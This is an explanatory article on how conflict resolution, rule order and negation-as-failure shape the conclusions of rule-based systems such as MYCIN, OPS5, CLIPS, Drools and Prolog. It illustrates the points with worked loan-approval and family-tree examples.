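# How conflict resolution, rule order and meta-rules shape what symbolic AI systems conclude

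## Rules, facts and the program that applies them

A rule-based system stores knowledge as separate statements, mostly facts and if-then rules, and uses a general-purpose program to draw conclusions from them. It is a form of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols that people can read rather than as the numerical weights of a neural network. From the 1970s on, researchers and companies built many rule-based systems for specialised work, called expert systems. MYCIN, from Stanford, advised physicians on bacterial infections. XCON, from Carnegie Mellon University, configured computers for the manufacturer DEC and, according to Brachman and Levesque's *Rules in Production Systems* (2005), had nearly 10,000 rules.

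Much of the appeal lies in the readable statements, since a doctor can check a medical rule without knowing how to program. But the statements do nothing until the second program applies them, and that program has to choose which one to use next and when to stop. Reading every statement may or may not be enough to know what the system will do, and the answer differs between MYCIN, OPS5 (a language for writing rule-based programs), Prolog (a programming language with roots in logic) and Cyc (a very large store of common-sense knowledge).

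### The parts of a rule-based system

An assertion is a fact or rule that the system stores in a form a person can read as a claim. Chappell's lecture slides, *Prolog* (2026), describe facts as statements known to be true and rules as ways to find other true statements. MYCIN had some 200 rules when Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) reported on it in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*. Under one of these rules, if the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the bloodstream), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7, where 1 means certainty) that the organism is bacteroides. MYCIN stored this rule as executable code and could translate it into English automatically. Davis and colleagues wanted each rule to be a "single, modular chunk of knowledge",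 with all the necessary context in its conditions, so that it made sense on its own.

The assertions make up the knowledge base. A separate working memory holds the data of the case at hand, such as one patient's test results, and whatever the system has concluded about that case so far. The inference engine is the program that applies the assertions to the case. These parts can come from different people. In an example from *Fundamentals of Expert Systems*, a commercial vendor supplies the engine, a consulting firm compiles the rules and the user enters the data. The people who wrote the rules may therefore know little about the program that runs them.

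Control is everything that determines which assertions the system uses and when, as opposed to what they mean. Much of it is in the engine, but some is in what looks like layout, such as the order in which someone typed the rules.

### Forward and backward chaining

Forward chaining works from known facts to conclusions. Brachman and Levesque break it into a repeating cycle. The engine first finds every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies; these matches are the conflict set. It then picks one match from the set, a step called conflict resolution. Finally, it fires the rule by carrying out the rule's actions on the working memory, and the cycle starts again. The engine stops when no rule can fire.

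Their first example has two rules for laying out bricks by size. The first applies when the hand is empty and picks up a brick from the heap, provided no larger brick is there. The second puts the brick in the hand down at the next free place. With bricks of sizes 10, 30 and 20 on the heap, the system fires six times and ends with 30 in first place, 20 in second and 10 in third. Only one rule can fire at any moment, so there is no conflict to resolve, and a reader can work out the whole run on paper. Two bricks of equal size would create a conflict, because both would match the first rule at once.

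Backward chaining works in the opposite direction, from a possible conclusion back to the facts that would settle it. The engine looks for rules that would establish the conclusion and treats their conditions as new questions. The textbook chapter *Control structures for rule-based systems* applies both forward and backward chaining to the same nine rules. The example has two possible final conclusions, goal 1 and goal 2, and two facts, fact 2 and fact 3.

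Working backward, the engine starts with goal 1. One rule for it needs fact 1, which is missing. The other needs both *a* and *b*, and *a* holds only if the engine cannot prove *d*. Facts 2 and 3 prove *d*, so *a* fails, goal 1 fails, and the engine never checks *b*. It moves on to goal 2, which needs *c*. The rule for *c* gives the value 2 if the engine cannot prove *e*, and *e* needs fact 4, which is also missing. Goal 2 therefore succeeds with the value 2. Working forward, the engine starts from facts 2 and 3, derives *d*, and from *d* derives *b*, which it never uses. When nothing more follows, it turns to the conditions with "not", finds *e* unproved, derives *c*, and reaches goal 2 with the same value, 2.

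The chapter favours backward chaining where there are many more facts than possible conclusions, and forward chaining where a few facts could lead to many conclusions. Backward chaining also lets the system ask for a fact only when it needs one. In the chapter's example, a program for diagnosing a car, the user would not want to look for loose wires before the program has ruled out a flat battery.

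### What follows from a set of assertions

Some conclusions follow from a set of assertions whether or not a program derives them. Logicians define this precisely using models. A model of a set of sentences is, roughly, an interpretation under which they are all true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on model-theoretic conceptions of logical consequence gives the standard definition: a sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if and only if every model of the set is also a model of the sentence. Suppose the assertions are that Ann is a parent of Bob and that every parent of a person is an ancestor of that person. It follows that Ann is an ancestor of Bob. It does not follow that Bob has only one recorded parent or that Ann has no other children, because the assertions also have models in which those things are false.

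An inference engine is sound if it derives only what follows from the assertions, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. The terms come from logic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, a deductive system is sound if no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if there is a deduction for every valid argument.

A program can fail to prove something that its deductive method can prove, because the method determines which steps are valid but not which to take first. *Logical Foundations of Prolog*, an introduction to the logic behind that language, gives an example with two assertions, "*a* if *a*" and "*a*". The conclusion *a* follows, since it is one of the assertions. A depth-first engine pursues one line of reasoning to its end before trying another. If it takes up the rule first, it tries to prove *a* by proving *a*,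 repeats this step endlessly, and never gets to the fact.

Reasoning is monotonic if adding a fact never withdraws an earlier conclusion. For example, if a program has concluded that Ann is Bob's ancestor, no new fact about the family will change that. The plain rules of Prolog are monotonic, and the course notes *Negation as Failure* point out that a program using only these rules can never conclude that something is false, because more information can always be added to the knowledge base. To get a usable "not", designers add the closed-world assumption, under which the engine treats whatever it cannot prove as false. Reasoning is then no longer monotonic, because the program can conclude that Ann has only one child and later withdraw that conclusion when someone records a second.

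### Kowalski's separation of logic from control

The title of the logician Robert Kowalski's 1979 paper, *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, is the standard formula for separating the content of a program from the way a machine uses it. In Kowalski's account, the logic component of an algorithm is the knowledge it uses to solve a problem, and the control component is the strategy for using that knowledge. The logic fixes what the algorithm means, and control "only affects its efficiency", so a programmer can improve the control without changing the logic. Kowalski argued that programs would more often be correct, and would be easier to improve, if their text kept the two apart.

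Kowalski credits Pat Hayes with the earlier idea that computation is controlled deduction, and notes that Codd had made a similar case for databases. Ten years earlier, John McCarthy and Hayes had distinguished two demands on a knowledge-based system. As Yuret (1997) summarises them in *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction*, the system's language must be able to express what people want to state, and the system must be able to reach common conclusions efficiently. Cyc later used a separate level to meet each demand.

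A family database illustrates Kowalski's point. The rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose the database holds 10,000 parent-child pairs and the query asks for Ann's grandchildren. If the engine starts with the first condition and finds that Ann has two children, it needs one lookup to find them and one more for each child's own children, three in all. If it starts with the second condition, it lists all 10,000 pairs and checks for each one whether the parent in it is Ann's child. Both orders give the same grandchildren.

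If an engine is sound, every conclusion it reaches follows from the assertions, whatever order it works in. If its reasoning is also monotonic, later conclusions cannot cancel earlier ones. Given the same assertions, two such engines can differ only in which consequences they have found at a given moment, and if both run until they have found every consequence, they end with the same list.

Many rule-based systems do not meet these conditions. In the systems that Brachman and Levesque describe, a rule's actions can remove or modify items in working memory as well as add them. One of their rules matches a person of a certain age and a birthday, then deletes the birthday and raises the age by one. The new age does not follow logically from the old one, which is no longer in working memory. A condition can also test for the absence of an item, and it succeeds when nothing in working memory matches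 at that moment. The timing of such tests did not matter in the bricks example because the conflict set never held more than one match. With two matches, the result can depend on when the test is made.

### Two rules and one loan application

Consider a lender whose system has these two rules.

- Rule 1: if an application is complete and has no flag, approve it.
- Rule 2: if an application comes from a country that is not on the lender's list, flag it.

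A complete application with no flag yet arrives from a country that is not on the list. The engine chains forward and does not fire the same rule twice on the same data. Both rules match, so the conflict set contains both.

| | Rule 1 fires first | Rule 2 fires first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict set at the start | rules 1 and 2 | rules 1 and 2 |
| Added by the first firing | approval | flag |
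| Rules that can still fire | rule 2 | none |
| Final state | approved, with a flag | flagged, not approved |

In the left-hand column, the flag is added after the approval and changes nothing. If a third rule pays out on approval, the program sends the money under one order but not the other, even though the two rules are the same in both runs.

Whether the left-hand run is a malfunction depends on what "has no flag" means. A credit officer would probably take it to mean that there is no reason to flag the application, and on that reading the engine has broken rule 1. The engine tests only whether a flag is in the working memory now, and on that reading it has followed both rules. The English sentence does not specify which meaning applies.

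A different engine can match the officer's reading. *Control structures for rule-based systems* requires forward chaining to prove every fact it can without using "not" conditions before it tests any of them. The engine therefore skips rule 1 at first, fires rule 2, and then finds that rule 1's "no flag" condition fails. Backward chaining gives the same result. To decide whether to approve, the engine checks the "no flag" condition by trying to prove that there is a flag. It succeeds by rule 2 and refuses approval. The order of the rules doesn't matter under either procedure.

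Postponing the "not" conditions does not always work. If rule 2 instead flagged any application with no identity check on file, and there were no check, both rules would test for absence and the engine would postpone both. One procedure in the chapter then tries the postponed rules in their written order, so if rule 1 comes first, the application is approved as before. The chapter warns that this procedure is reliable only if no rule tests for the absence of something that a later rule can conclude. For some rule sets, order provably makes no difference, a property called confluence, but a person has to check for it, and reading the rules one at a time does not establish it.

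Davis and colleagues saw the same danger in MYCIN. Their method assumed that the system could establish each condition of a rule without affecting the others. Where that assumption failed, they wrote, the results would depend on the order in which the system collected evidence.

### The four effects of control

Kowalski confined control to efficiency. In *Control structures for rule-based systems* the choice of order can affect both "success and efficiency", and the loan goes a step beyond that. So there are four things that control can change in a rule-based system:

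1. **Speed.** The system reaches the same conclusions with more or less work, as with Ann's grandchildren.
2. **The sequence of steps and questions.** The system reaches the same conclusions by another route, and a user may face different questions on the way, or the same ones in a different order.
3. **Whether the system finds a conclusion that follows.** The conclusion is a consequence of the assertions, but the engine never gets there, as with "*a* if *a*".
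4. **Which conclusion the system draws.** The same assertions and the same case lead to different results, as with the loan.

The first two are mostly harmless to someone who has read only the assertions, because that reader can still predict the answer. Under the third, the reader is right about what follows from the assertions but wrong to expect the system to produce it. Kowalski's formula can perhaps cover this case, since a search that never ends is the extreme case of an inefficient one and the engine has not drawn a false conclusion. The formula cannot cover the fourth, where the reader may predict the wrong answer.

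One effect can also lead to another. If a search has a time limit, a slow order of work can miss a conclusion that a fast one would have reached, so the first effect leads to the third. Under the closed-world assumption, the third then leads to the fourth. For example, suppose the lender's engine chains backward and stops after a fixed number of steps, and the proof that a country is off the list takes more steps than that. The engine stops before it has proved the flag, treats the flag as absent, and approves the loan.

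## How OPS5 chooses which rule to fire

The loan application in the previous section left two rules in the conflict set, and the result depended on which fired first. OPS5, the language used to write the large configuration program XCON, has two procedures for choosing which rule to fire. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) defines both exactly, and they are short enough to run by hand.

Charles Forgy designed the first OPS language at Carnegie Mellon in 1975 with John McDermott, Allen Newell and Michael Rychener. The abstract of another of his 1981 papers, reproduced in the *OPS5* entry of HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, describes OPS5 as having no particular control strategy built in. Programmers instead use its conflict resolution procedure to build their own strategies.

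### Time tags and the cycle

Working memory in OPS5 is a collection of elements. Each element has a class, such as *application*, and usually some attributes with values, such as a status and an amount. The interpreter (OPS5's inference engine) gives each element a time tag, a unique whole number that is higher for more recent elements. When a rule modifies an element, OPS5 deletes the old version and adds the new one with a new tag.

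OPS5 runs the forward-chaining cycle of matching, selecting and acting. Each combination of working-memory elements that satisfies a rule counts as a separate match. Forgy calls the pairing of a rule with its list of elements an instantiation, and the conflict set consists of instantiations. When a rule fires, its actions take effect one at a time, in the order the programmer wrote them, and an action can also halt the run. Forgy's interpreters begin each cycle with selection and end it with matching, so a programmer who stops the run between cycles sees a conflict set that fits the current working memory.

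Matching every rule against every combination of elements on each cycle would take an enormous amount of computation. According to *Conflict Resolution*, a page of lecture notes, OPS5 avoids this by using Forgy's Rete method to work out only how the last firing changed the conflict set. Rete affects only speed, since the conflict set is the same either way.

### The LEX strategy

The first of the two strategies, LEX (short for lexicographic), applies four steps in order and stops as soon as one instantiation ranks above all the others.

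1. Discard every instantiation that has already fired. If none remains, select nothing.
2. Sort the time tags of each remaining instantiation from newest to oldest and compare the lists place by place. The higher tag at the first difference wins. If one list runs out before any difference appears, the longer list wins.
3. If there is still a tie, count the tests that each rule's conditions make on constants and variables. The rule with more tests wins.
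4. If there is still a tie, pick one arbitrarily.

Step 1 is refraction, which prevents a rule from firing forever on the same data, as could happen in early production systems. The name comes from the refractory period of a nerve cell, during which the cell cannot fire again, according to *OPS5 Reference*, a course handout. Forgy counts two instantiations as the same if they have the same rule and the same list of elements (with the same time tags), and the instantiation has not left the conflict set in between. The third requirement matters for rules that test for an absence. If an element enters working memory and makes such a rule inapplicable, the rule can fire again on the same data after that element is removed.

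Step 2, recency, gives the search what *Conflict Resolution* calls a "depth-first" bias, because the rules that can use the newest result fire first. In the bricks example, two bricks of equal size would give one rule two matches in the conflict set, and OPS5 would pick up the brick with the higher tag.

Step 3 is specificity, which OPS5 compares only if instantiations tie on recency. Since no two elements have the same tag, two instantiations can tie only if they match exactly the same elements. *OPS5 Reference* shows a run in which two rules both match elements 10 and 8, and the rule with five tests fires instead of the rule with four. The choice doesn't affect that program's output, because both rules print the largest remaining number and delete it.

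In the loan example, rule 1 approves a complete application that has no flag, and rule 2 flags an application from a country that is not on the lender's list. If the flag and the list are separate elements, both rules match only the application, because a "not" condition matches no element. The rules then tie on recency, and the number of tests decides which one fires. The handout counts one test for each class name and one for each value to compare, but none for a variable's first appearance.

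- Rule 1 makes four tests: there is an application, its status is complete, there is no flag, and the flag would have to be for this application.
- Rule 2 makes three: there is an application, there is no list entry, and the entry would have to name this country.

So OPS5 fires rule 1 and approves the loan. If a programmer adds to rule 2 the requirement that the application be complete, the rules tie at four tests and the choice is arbitrary. If the programmer also requires the amount to be above zero, rule 2 has five tests, the flag comes first, and rule 1 no longer applies. For a lender that receives only complete applications for positive amounts, neither addition changes which applications rule 2 covers.

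Forgy prefers the more specific rule because it applies in fewer cases, so it is more likely to be appropriate when it does apply. This reasoning is convincing when one rule is a special case of the other, but that isn't true of rules 1 and 2, so the number of tests has no bearing on which should fire first.

Forgy's manual covers three interpreters, one written in BLISS and two in dialects of Lisp, and sets no rule for how any of them should make the arbitrary pick in step 4. Two interpreters could therefore give different answers from the same rules and data.

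### The MEA strategy, and a case where the two disagree

The second strategy, MEA (means-ends analysis), adds one step straight after refraction. The interpreter looks only at the element that matches each rule's first condition, and the instantiation with the newest such element wins. If that leaves a tie, the interpreter compares the remaining elements by recency as in LEX, then compares the number of tests, and then picks arbitrarily. The order of the conditions inside a rule therefore affects its rank under MEA but not under LEX.

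Suppose the lender's working memory holds these five elements, entered one at a time.

| Time tag | Element |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | task: check income |
| 2 | passport: expired |
| 3 | applicant: lives in Leeds |
| 4 | task: check identity |
| 5 | payslip: income is sufficient |

There are two rules.

- Rule A: if the task is to check identity, and the passport has expired, and there is no recommendation yet, recommend refusal.
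- Rule B: if the task is to check income, and the payslip shows sufficient income, and there is no recommendation yet, recommend approval.

Rule A matches elements 4 and 2, in that order. Rule B matches elements 1 and 5. Nothing matches element 3.

| | LEX | MEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags in the first comparison | A: 4, B: 5 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| Rule that fires | B | A |
| Element 6 | recommendation: approve | recommendation: refuse |
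| Conflict set afterwards | empty | empty |

Both columns have the same rules, facts and order of entry. A user can switch strategies with a single command at the terminal, which changes the system's conclusion from approval to refusal. This change in conclusion is the fourth effect of control.

Whichever rule fires first blocks the other by adding a recommendation, which makes the other's last condition false. An OPS5 rule can delete only elements that it has matched or created, so rule A could not have removed the payslip directly. Deleting the recommendation afterwards would not let the losing rule fire. Both rules would return to the conflict set, and because the winner had left it in the meantime, refraction would no longer exclude it and it would win again on the same tags.

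Without the "no recommendation yet" conditions, both rules would eventually fire under either strategy, leaving both recommendations in working memory. But if a third rule sends any recommendation to the applicant and halts, the firing order still determines the outcome. The third rule matches the first recommendation as soon as it is added. Because that recommendation is the newest element, the third rule fires next, and the other recommendation never appears.

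A credit officer would probably object that an expired passport should prevent approval regardless of the payslip. If so, rule B should also require that the identity check has succeeded. Rule B then could not fire on these data, and the system would refuse the application under either LEX or MEA. As the rules are written, the decision depends on the strategy.

### Goal elements

Elements 1 and 4 serve a different purpose from the other three. The passport and the payslip are facts about the case, while "task: check identity" records what the program should be working on. OPS5 programmers call elements like this goals or contexts, and put them in working memory to control what the program does.

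The first sample rule in Forgy's OPS5 manual has a goal as its first condition. If there is an *active* goal to find a block of a certain colour, and there is a block of that colour, the rule creates a result that points to the block and changes the goal's status to *satisfied*. The rule then no longer applies to that goal, so the search ends after one block even if there are ten of that colour.

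MEA is designed for rules that begin with a goal. The interpreter compares the goals first, and rules for the newest goal take priority. Forgy writes that under LEX a system is unlikely to be distracted from a subtask by leftovers from earlier ones, and that under MEA it cannot be distracted from its current task. The late payslip in the example is such a distraction. It belongs to the older income check, but under LEX the system turns to it because it is new.

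A goal can also work like a subroutine, a piece of code that does one job and then returns control to whatever called it. Suppose the programmer adds rule C, which deletes the task of checking identity whenever that task is present. Under MEA, rules A and C tie on their first condition because both match element 4. Rule A wins because it also matches a further element, the passport. If the passport is valid, rule A does not match, so rule C fires and deletes element 4. The program then returns to the income check, where rule B recommends approval. Rule C has no condition requiring the identity work to be finished, but it fires only then because it has fewer conditions than the other identity rules.

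In this way, facts control which rules can fire. Someone who reads rule A can see that it belongs to the identity check, but can't tell from the rules which task will be newest at a given moment, because that depends on which rule created which task and when. *OPS5 Reference* gives an extreme example, a class called Print-Results that has no attributes. An element of that class lets the printing rules fire just by being present.

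The practice fits OPS5's design. Forgy explains in the paper extracted by HOPL that the cycle is the only control the interpreter imposes, and that users who want subroutines have to program them. Georgeff's *A Framework for Control in Production Systems* instead proposed a formal model in which the programmer specifies control directly, independently of conflict resolution. He claimed that control constructs built on this model would keep the modularity and flexibility that people wanted from rules, and that existing schemes did not.

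### How small changes alter a rule's rank

Since rank depends on tags and tests, a programmer can change it without meaning to.

**Adding a condition.** Under LEX, adding a condition that matches an element always ranks the new version of a rule above the old one. The new version's sorted list of tags is one entry longer, so it either has the higher tag where the two lists first differ or continues after the shorter list ends. The rule's rank against unrelated rules can change too. Suppose someone adds "and there is a payslip on file" to rule A, perhaps to make sure that the file is complete. Rule A now matches elements 5, 4 and 2, while rule B matches 5 and 1. The first tags are equal and 4 beats 1 in the second place, so LEX now puts rule A first, and the program recommends refusal. Rule A already applied before the change, and the new condition only raised its rank.

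Listing the payslip before the task in rule B changes the recommendation to approval, even though the rule means the same in English. Under MEA, its first time tag is now 5 instead of 1, so rule B beats rule A.

Re-entering a fact can change which rule fires. If a clerk deletes the passport record and re-enters it unchanged, it gets tag 6. Rule A then has tags 6 and 4, and it wins under LEX. Similarly, re-entering the task "check income" makes rule B win under MEA. The fact doesn't have to leave working memory. *OPS5 Reference* gives an example of a rule that modifies an element without changing any of its values, which only gives it a newer time tag.

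A rule's last action produces the newest element, so if a rule creates the task "check identity" and then the task "check income", MEA starts with income. A programmer who wants identity checked first has to write the two actions in reverse order.

A new tag also cancels refraction, because OPS5 treats a modified element as a different element, so a rule can fire more than once for the same case. For example, a rule might pay out on any application whose status is *approved*, where the application element also holds the applicant's telephone number. If another rule corrects the telephone number after the payment, the application gets a new tag, the payment rule has a fresh instantiation, and the lender pays again. To prevent this, the programmer has to make the payment rule change the status, or record the payment and test for the record.

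In all these examples, the knowledge base reads the same in English before and after the change, or differs only by a condition that was true anyway. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have no reason to expect a different recommendation.

### McDermott and Forgy's evaluation

These side effects come from a deliberate choice. McDermott and Forgy (1977), in *Production system conflict resolution strategies*, evaluated individual conflict resolution rules, and strategies that combine several of them, against criteria they developed for the purpose. A programmer can carefully hand-craft a small system for a limited environment, but McDermott and Forgy were concerned with systems that have to grow and meet many demands, sometimes competing and sometimes unexpected. Such a system needs "qualitatively different" support from its interpreter, and they asked how much of that support conflict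 resolution could provide.

LEX and MEA are combined strategies of this sort, and Forgy justifies them in the manual on similar grounds. He writes that refraction, recency and specificity make it easy to add rules to an existing set and have the new ones fire at the right time, and to imitate loops and subroutine calls. The manual does not test these claims and refers the reader elsewhere for the defence.

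The claim is strongest for exceptions. Suppose a lender has a rule that approves any application if there is no decision yet, and wants to refuse bankrupt applicants. The programmer writes a second rule with the same conditions plus one requiring a bankruptcy record for the applicant. The second rule matches the same elements as the first plus one more, so it outranks the first whenever both apply. (Under MEA this holds as long as the new condition does not come first.) The programmer doesn't have to edit the old rule or even know where it is, which is a real advantage in a system with hundreds of rules.

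The claim is weaker when neither competing rule is an exception to the other, as with the two loan rules and with rules A and B. OPS5 still chooses one, but for reasons (one more test, a later payslip) that have nothing to do with lending. When a programmer adds a rule to a large set and it competes with another, the right behaviour follows automatically if one rule is an exception to the other. Otherwise the behaviour is accidental, and OPS5 does not indicate which case applies.

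### Salience and strategies in later engines

Later engines kept the conflict set, often under the name "agenda", and many also let the programmer set a rule's priority directly by giving it a number. CLIPS, a rule language first developed at NASA, and Drools, an open-source engine for business rules, call this number salience. The rule with the higher salience fires first, whatever the data. The programmer could therefore settle the lender's case under any strategy by giving rule A a higher salience than rule B. Randall Davis, one of the MYCIN researchers, criticised numeric priorities and proposed rules about rules instead.

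| Engine | Priority number | Strategy | Remaining ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPS5 | none | LEX or MEA | arbitrary |
| CLIPS | salience | one of seven, depth by default | arbitrary |
| Drools 5 | salience | last in, first out | arbitrary |
| KnowledgeWorks | priority | any sequence of twelve tactics | unspecified |

According to an older edition of the CLIPS *Basic Programming Guide* (the current one covers version 6.4.2), CLIPS orders rules first by salience, then orders rules of equal salience by the strategy in effect. The seven strategies are depth, breadth, simplicity, complexity, LEX, MEA and random. Under depth, a newly matched rule goes ahead of older matches with the same salience. The CLIPS user's guide doesn't recommend any one strategy in general, because it is hard to tell whether one is clearly better without considering the application, and it may be hard even then.

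The older *Basic Programming Guide* says that CLIPS orders any rules still tied at this point arbitrarily but "not randomly". The order depends on how the current version of CLIPS implements rules, and the guide tells programmers not to rely on it. An arbitrary order can give the same answer in every test and then a different one after an upgrade, whereas a programmer would probably notice during testing if a random order made the results vary.

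The LEX strategy works differently in CLIPS and OPS5. In the older edition, CLIPS gives "not" conditions their own time tags, always lower than those of real elements, whereas OPS5 gives them none. Adding a "not" condition to a rule therefore lengthens the rule's list of tags in CLIPS but only increases its number of tests in OPS5.

KnowledgeWorks, a commercial toolkit for Lisp, has a more serious discrepancy. LispWorks' *KnowledgeWorks and Prolog User Guide* (2025) defines a strategy as a sequence of tactics that the programmer chooses from six tactics and their opposites. One tactic, lex, compares sorted lists place by place, as OPS5 does. But if one list runs out first, the shorter list wins, just as "car" comes before "cart" in a dictionary. Forgy's manual specifies the reverse. Yet the guide also says that the sequence lex, specificity is equivalent to OPS5's LEX, and that mea, lex,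 specificity is equivalent to OPS5's MEA. If Forgy's manual is right, the guide's description of lex and its claims of equivalence can't both be correct.

In the lender's example, this difference can reverse the decision. When rules A, B and C run under mea, then lex, then specificity, with the five elements entered in separate cycles, rules A and C tie on the first condition. On the lex step, rule A has the list 4, 2 and rule C has only 4. If the shorter list wins, rule C deletes the identity task before rule A has checked the passport, and rule B then approves the applicant despite the expired passport. If the longer list wins, as in OPS5, the applicant is refused. Anyone who moves an OPS5 program to KnowledgeWorks would need to test which list wins there.

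The default strategy in KnowledgeWorks is priority, then recency, then order, where order prefers the rule that was loaded earlier. The position of a rule in the file therefore decides some ties, and this behavior is documented. The toolkit's tutorial, an animal guessing game, also uses priorities. In the last cycle of a game, the rule that ends it and the rule that starts a new one both match. The ending rule has priority 15 and the starting rule has the default of 10, so the game ends.

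In Drools, too, the agenda orders the matched rules by a conflict resolution strategy, as Red Hat's *Execution control in the decision engine* explains. Red Hat's *Default Conflict Resolution Strategies*, from the manual for the older Drools 5, lists salience and then last in, first out. Under the second, matches produced by the same change to working memory have equal rank and fire in arbitrary order. The manual generally advises programmers not to count on rules firing in any particular order, and to write them without worrying about a flow. When a flow is needed, it lists other tools, such as agenda groups, which divide the rules into named sets. Red Hat's *State example decisions (forward chaining and conflict resolution)* solves the same ordering problem once with salience values and once with agenda groups.

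Given the five elements above and equal priorities, CLIPS, Drools 5 and KnowledgeWorks would all fire rule B by default, because the payslip came last and completed its match. Like LEX, they would recommend approval. If all five elements entered KnowledgeWorks at once, before the first cycle, the rules would tie on recency, and KnowledgeWorks would fire the one nearer the top of the file.

Drools has another way to reduce the influence of order. Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, the documentation of the current version, distinguishes stated insertion, in which a new fact stays until something removes it, from logical insertion, in which the engine withdraws the fact as soon as the conditions that produced it stop being true. If rule 1 of the loan example inserts its approval logically, the order of the two rules no longer affects the final state. If rule 1 fires first, the flag that rule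 2 adds makes the "no flag" condition false, and Drools withdraws the approval. This does not reverse a payment that has already gone out. Logical insertion would not help with rules A and B, because each recommendation would make its own condition false.

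## Clause order, cut and negation in Prolog

When several rules could prove the same thing, Prolog tries them in the order the programmer wrote them, whereas OPS5 compares time tags and counts tests to decide which rule fires. Within each rule, Prolog takes the conditions from left to right. A reader can therefore see the order of execution in the program text, but still has to work out when it matters.

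### Two readings of a rule

This program, adapted from Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz's *Clause ordering, goal ordering, and termination* (2003), records a family of five and defines who is an ancestor of whom.

```
parent(martha, charlotte).
parent(charlotte, caroline).
parent(caroline, laura).
parent(laura, rose).

ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

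The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a word that starts with a capital letter is a variable. Prolog programmers call each fact or rule a clause. There are two clauses for *ancestor*, a short one with one condition and a long one with two.

In *Logic Programming*, Apt (1990) gives two ways to interpret a clause. Read declaratively, the long clause means that X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. Read procedurally, it gives a way to show that X is an ancestor of Y: find a child Z of X, then show that Z is an ancestor of Y.

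The order of clauses and conditions does not affect their meaning as claims, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A", and a list of true statements stays true in any sequence. But order is essential when the program runs as a procedure. The manual for SICStus Prolog, one implementation of the language, describes it as the programmer's means of directing the system to run the program sensibly. In a program like this one, the clauses read as claims are the assertions, and their order is the control.

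### How Prolog searches for a proof

Prolog chains backward, using resolution. The engine keeps a list of goals it still has to prove, which at the start contains only the user's question. At each step it takes the leftmost goal and searches the program from the top for a clause whose conclusion matches. Matching, or unification, fills in variables on both sides only as far as needed to make the two identical. The engine then replaces the goal with the clause's conditions. Facts have no conditions, so a goal that matches a fact drops off the list. When the list is empty, the proof is complete, and the values filled in along the way are the answer.

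Suppose the user asks whether Martha is an ancestor of Caroline.

1. The short clause turns the question into the goal "Martha is a parent of Caroline". No fact matches.
2. The engine backtracks, which means that it undoes its latest choice and tries the next clause. The long clause produces two goals, "Martha is a parent of Z" and "Z is an ancestor of Caroline".
3. The leftmost goal matches the fact about Martha and Charlotte, so Z is Charlotte. The goal "Charlotte is an ancestor of Caroline" remains.
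4. The short clause turns that into "Charlotte is a parent of Caroline", which is a fact. The list is empty and the answer is yes.

This search is depth-first. If the user wants more answers, the engine backtracks and continues the search, so the order of the program text also determines the order in which answers appear.

### Soundness without completeness

A program with only facts and rules like these, without negation or the other special features described below, is called pure. Answers from pure programs are sound because each step replaces a goal with conditions that are enough to establish it. Any proof the engine finishes is therefore logically valid, whatever order it worked in.

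One exception comes from matching rather than from order. The fact `younger(P, father(P))` means that everyone is younger than their father. To answer the query `younger(X, X)`, whether anyone is younger than themselves, the engine has to match X with both P and the father of P, so X would have to be X's own father. The matching procedure in Apt's chapter rejects this match because it checks whether a variable occurs inside the term about to replace it. Most Prolog systems skip this "occurs check" by default to save time, and they answer yes. Programmers who need the guarantee can switch the check on, as Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026) did in *Case study*, a project on proving Prolog programs correct.

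Prolog loses the completeness of resolution because it tries clauses depth-first in their written order. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, state that if an answer follows from a pure program, resolution can derive that answer or a more general one. This holds whichever goal the engine takes first, so always taking the leftmost goal does not remove any proof.

It helps to picture all the possible lines of reasoning as a tree, with the earliest clause on the left at every fork. Some branches end in a proof, some end in failure and some go on forever. The engine explores the tree from left to right and cannot leave an infinite branch, so it finds a proof only if no infinite branch lies to the left of it. Baeten and Weijland (1987), in *Semantics for Prolog via term rewrite systems*, made this precise with a system in which earlier rules have priority, and an endless derivation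 that starts with an earlier rule blocks the later ones. One of their examples has three clauses:

```
p :- q.
p.
q :- q.
```

As with "*a* if *a*", the engine gets stuck in a rule and never reaches the fact *p*. But here the two clauses for *p* are harmless on their own, and the clause about *q* causes the failure. In a large program, that clause could be hundreds of lines away.

A breadth-first search, which advances every branch one step at a time, would find every proof but would have to keep all the unfinished branches in memory.

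### An ancestor program that never answers

Blackburn and colleagues reverse the order of the two ancestor clauses, and also reverse the conditions in the long one:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- ancestor(Z, Y), parent(X, Z).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
```

As logical statements, these clauses mean the same as before. But if the user asks whether Martha is an ancestor of Rose, the engine tries the long clause and looks for some Z who is an ancestor of Rose. To find one, it tries the long clause again and looks for another ancestor of Rose, and so on. It never checks any facts about parents, and it stops only when it runs out of memory and reports an error.

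Changing either order separately gives two more versions.

| Order of clauses and conditions | Is Martha an ancestor of Rose? | Is Rose an ancestor of Martha? | List Martha's descendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short clause first, *parent* before *ancestor* | yes | no | Charlotte, Caroline, Laura, Rose |
| long clause first, *parent* before *ancestor* | yes | no | Rose, Laura, Caroline, Charlotte |
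| short clause first, *ancestor* before *parent* | yes | never answers | Charlotte, Caroline, Laura, Rose, then never stops |
| long clause first, *ancestor* before *parent* | never answers | never answers | never answers |

The order of the conditions determines whether the tree has an infinite branch. When *parent* comes first, each use of the long clause moves one generation down the family, so every branch ends because the family is finite. When *ancestor* comes first, the engine can apply the long clause forever without moving down a generation. The order of the clauses determines which side the infinite branch is on. With the short clause first, it is on the right, so the engine finds every true answer before it gets stuck. But the engine can never answer "no", because that requires searching the whole tree.

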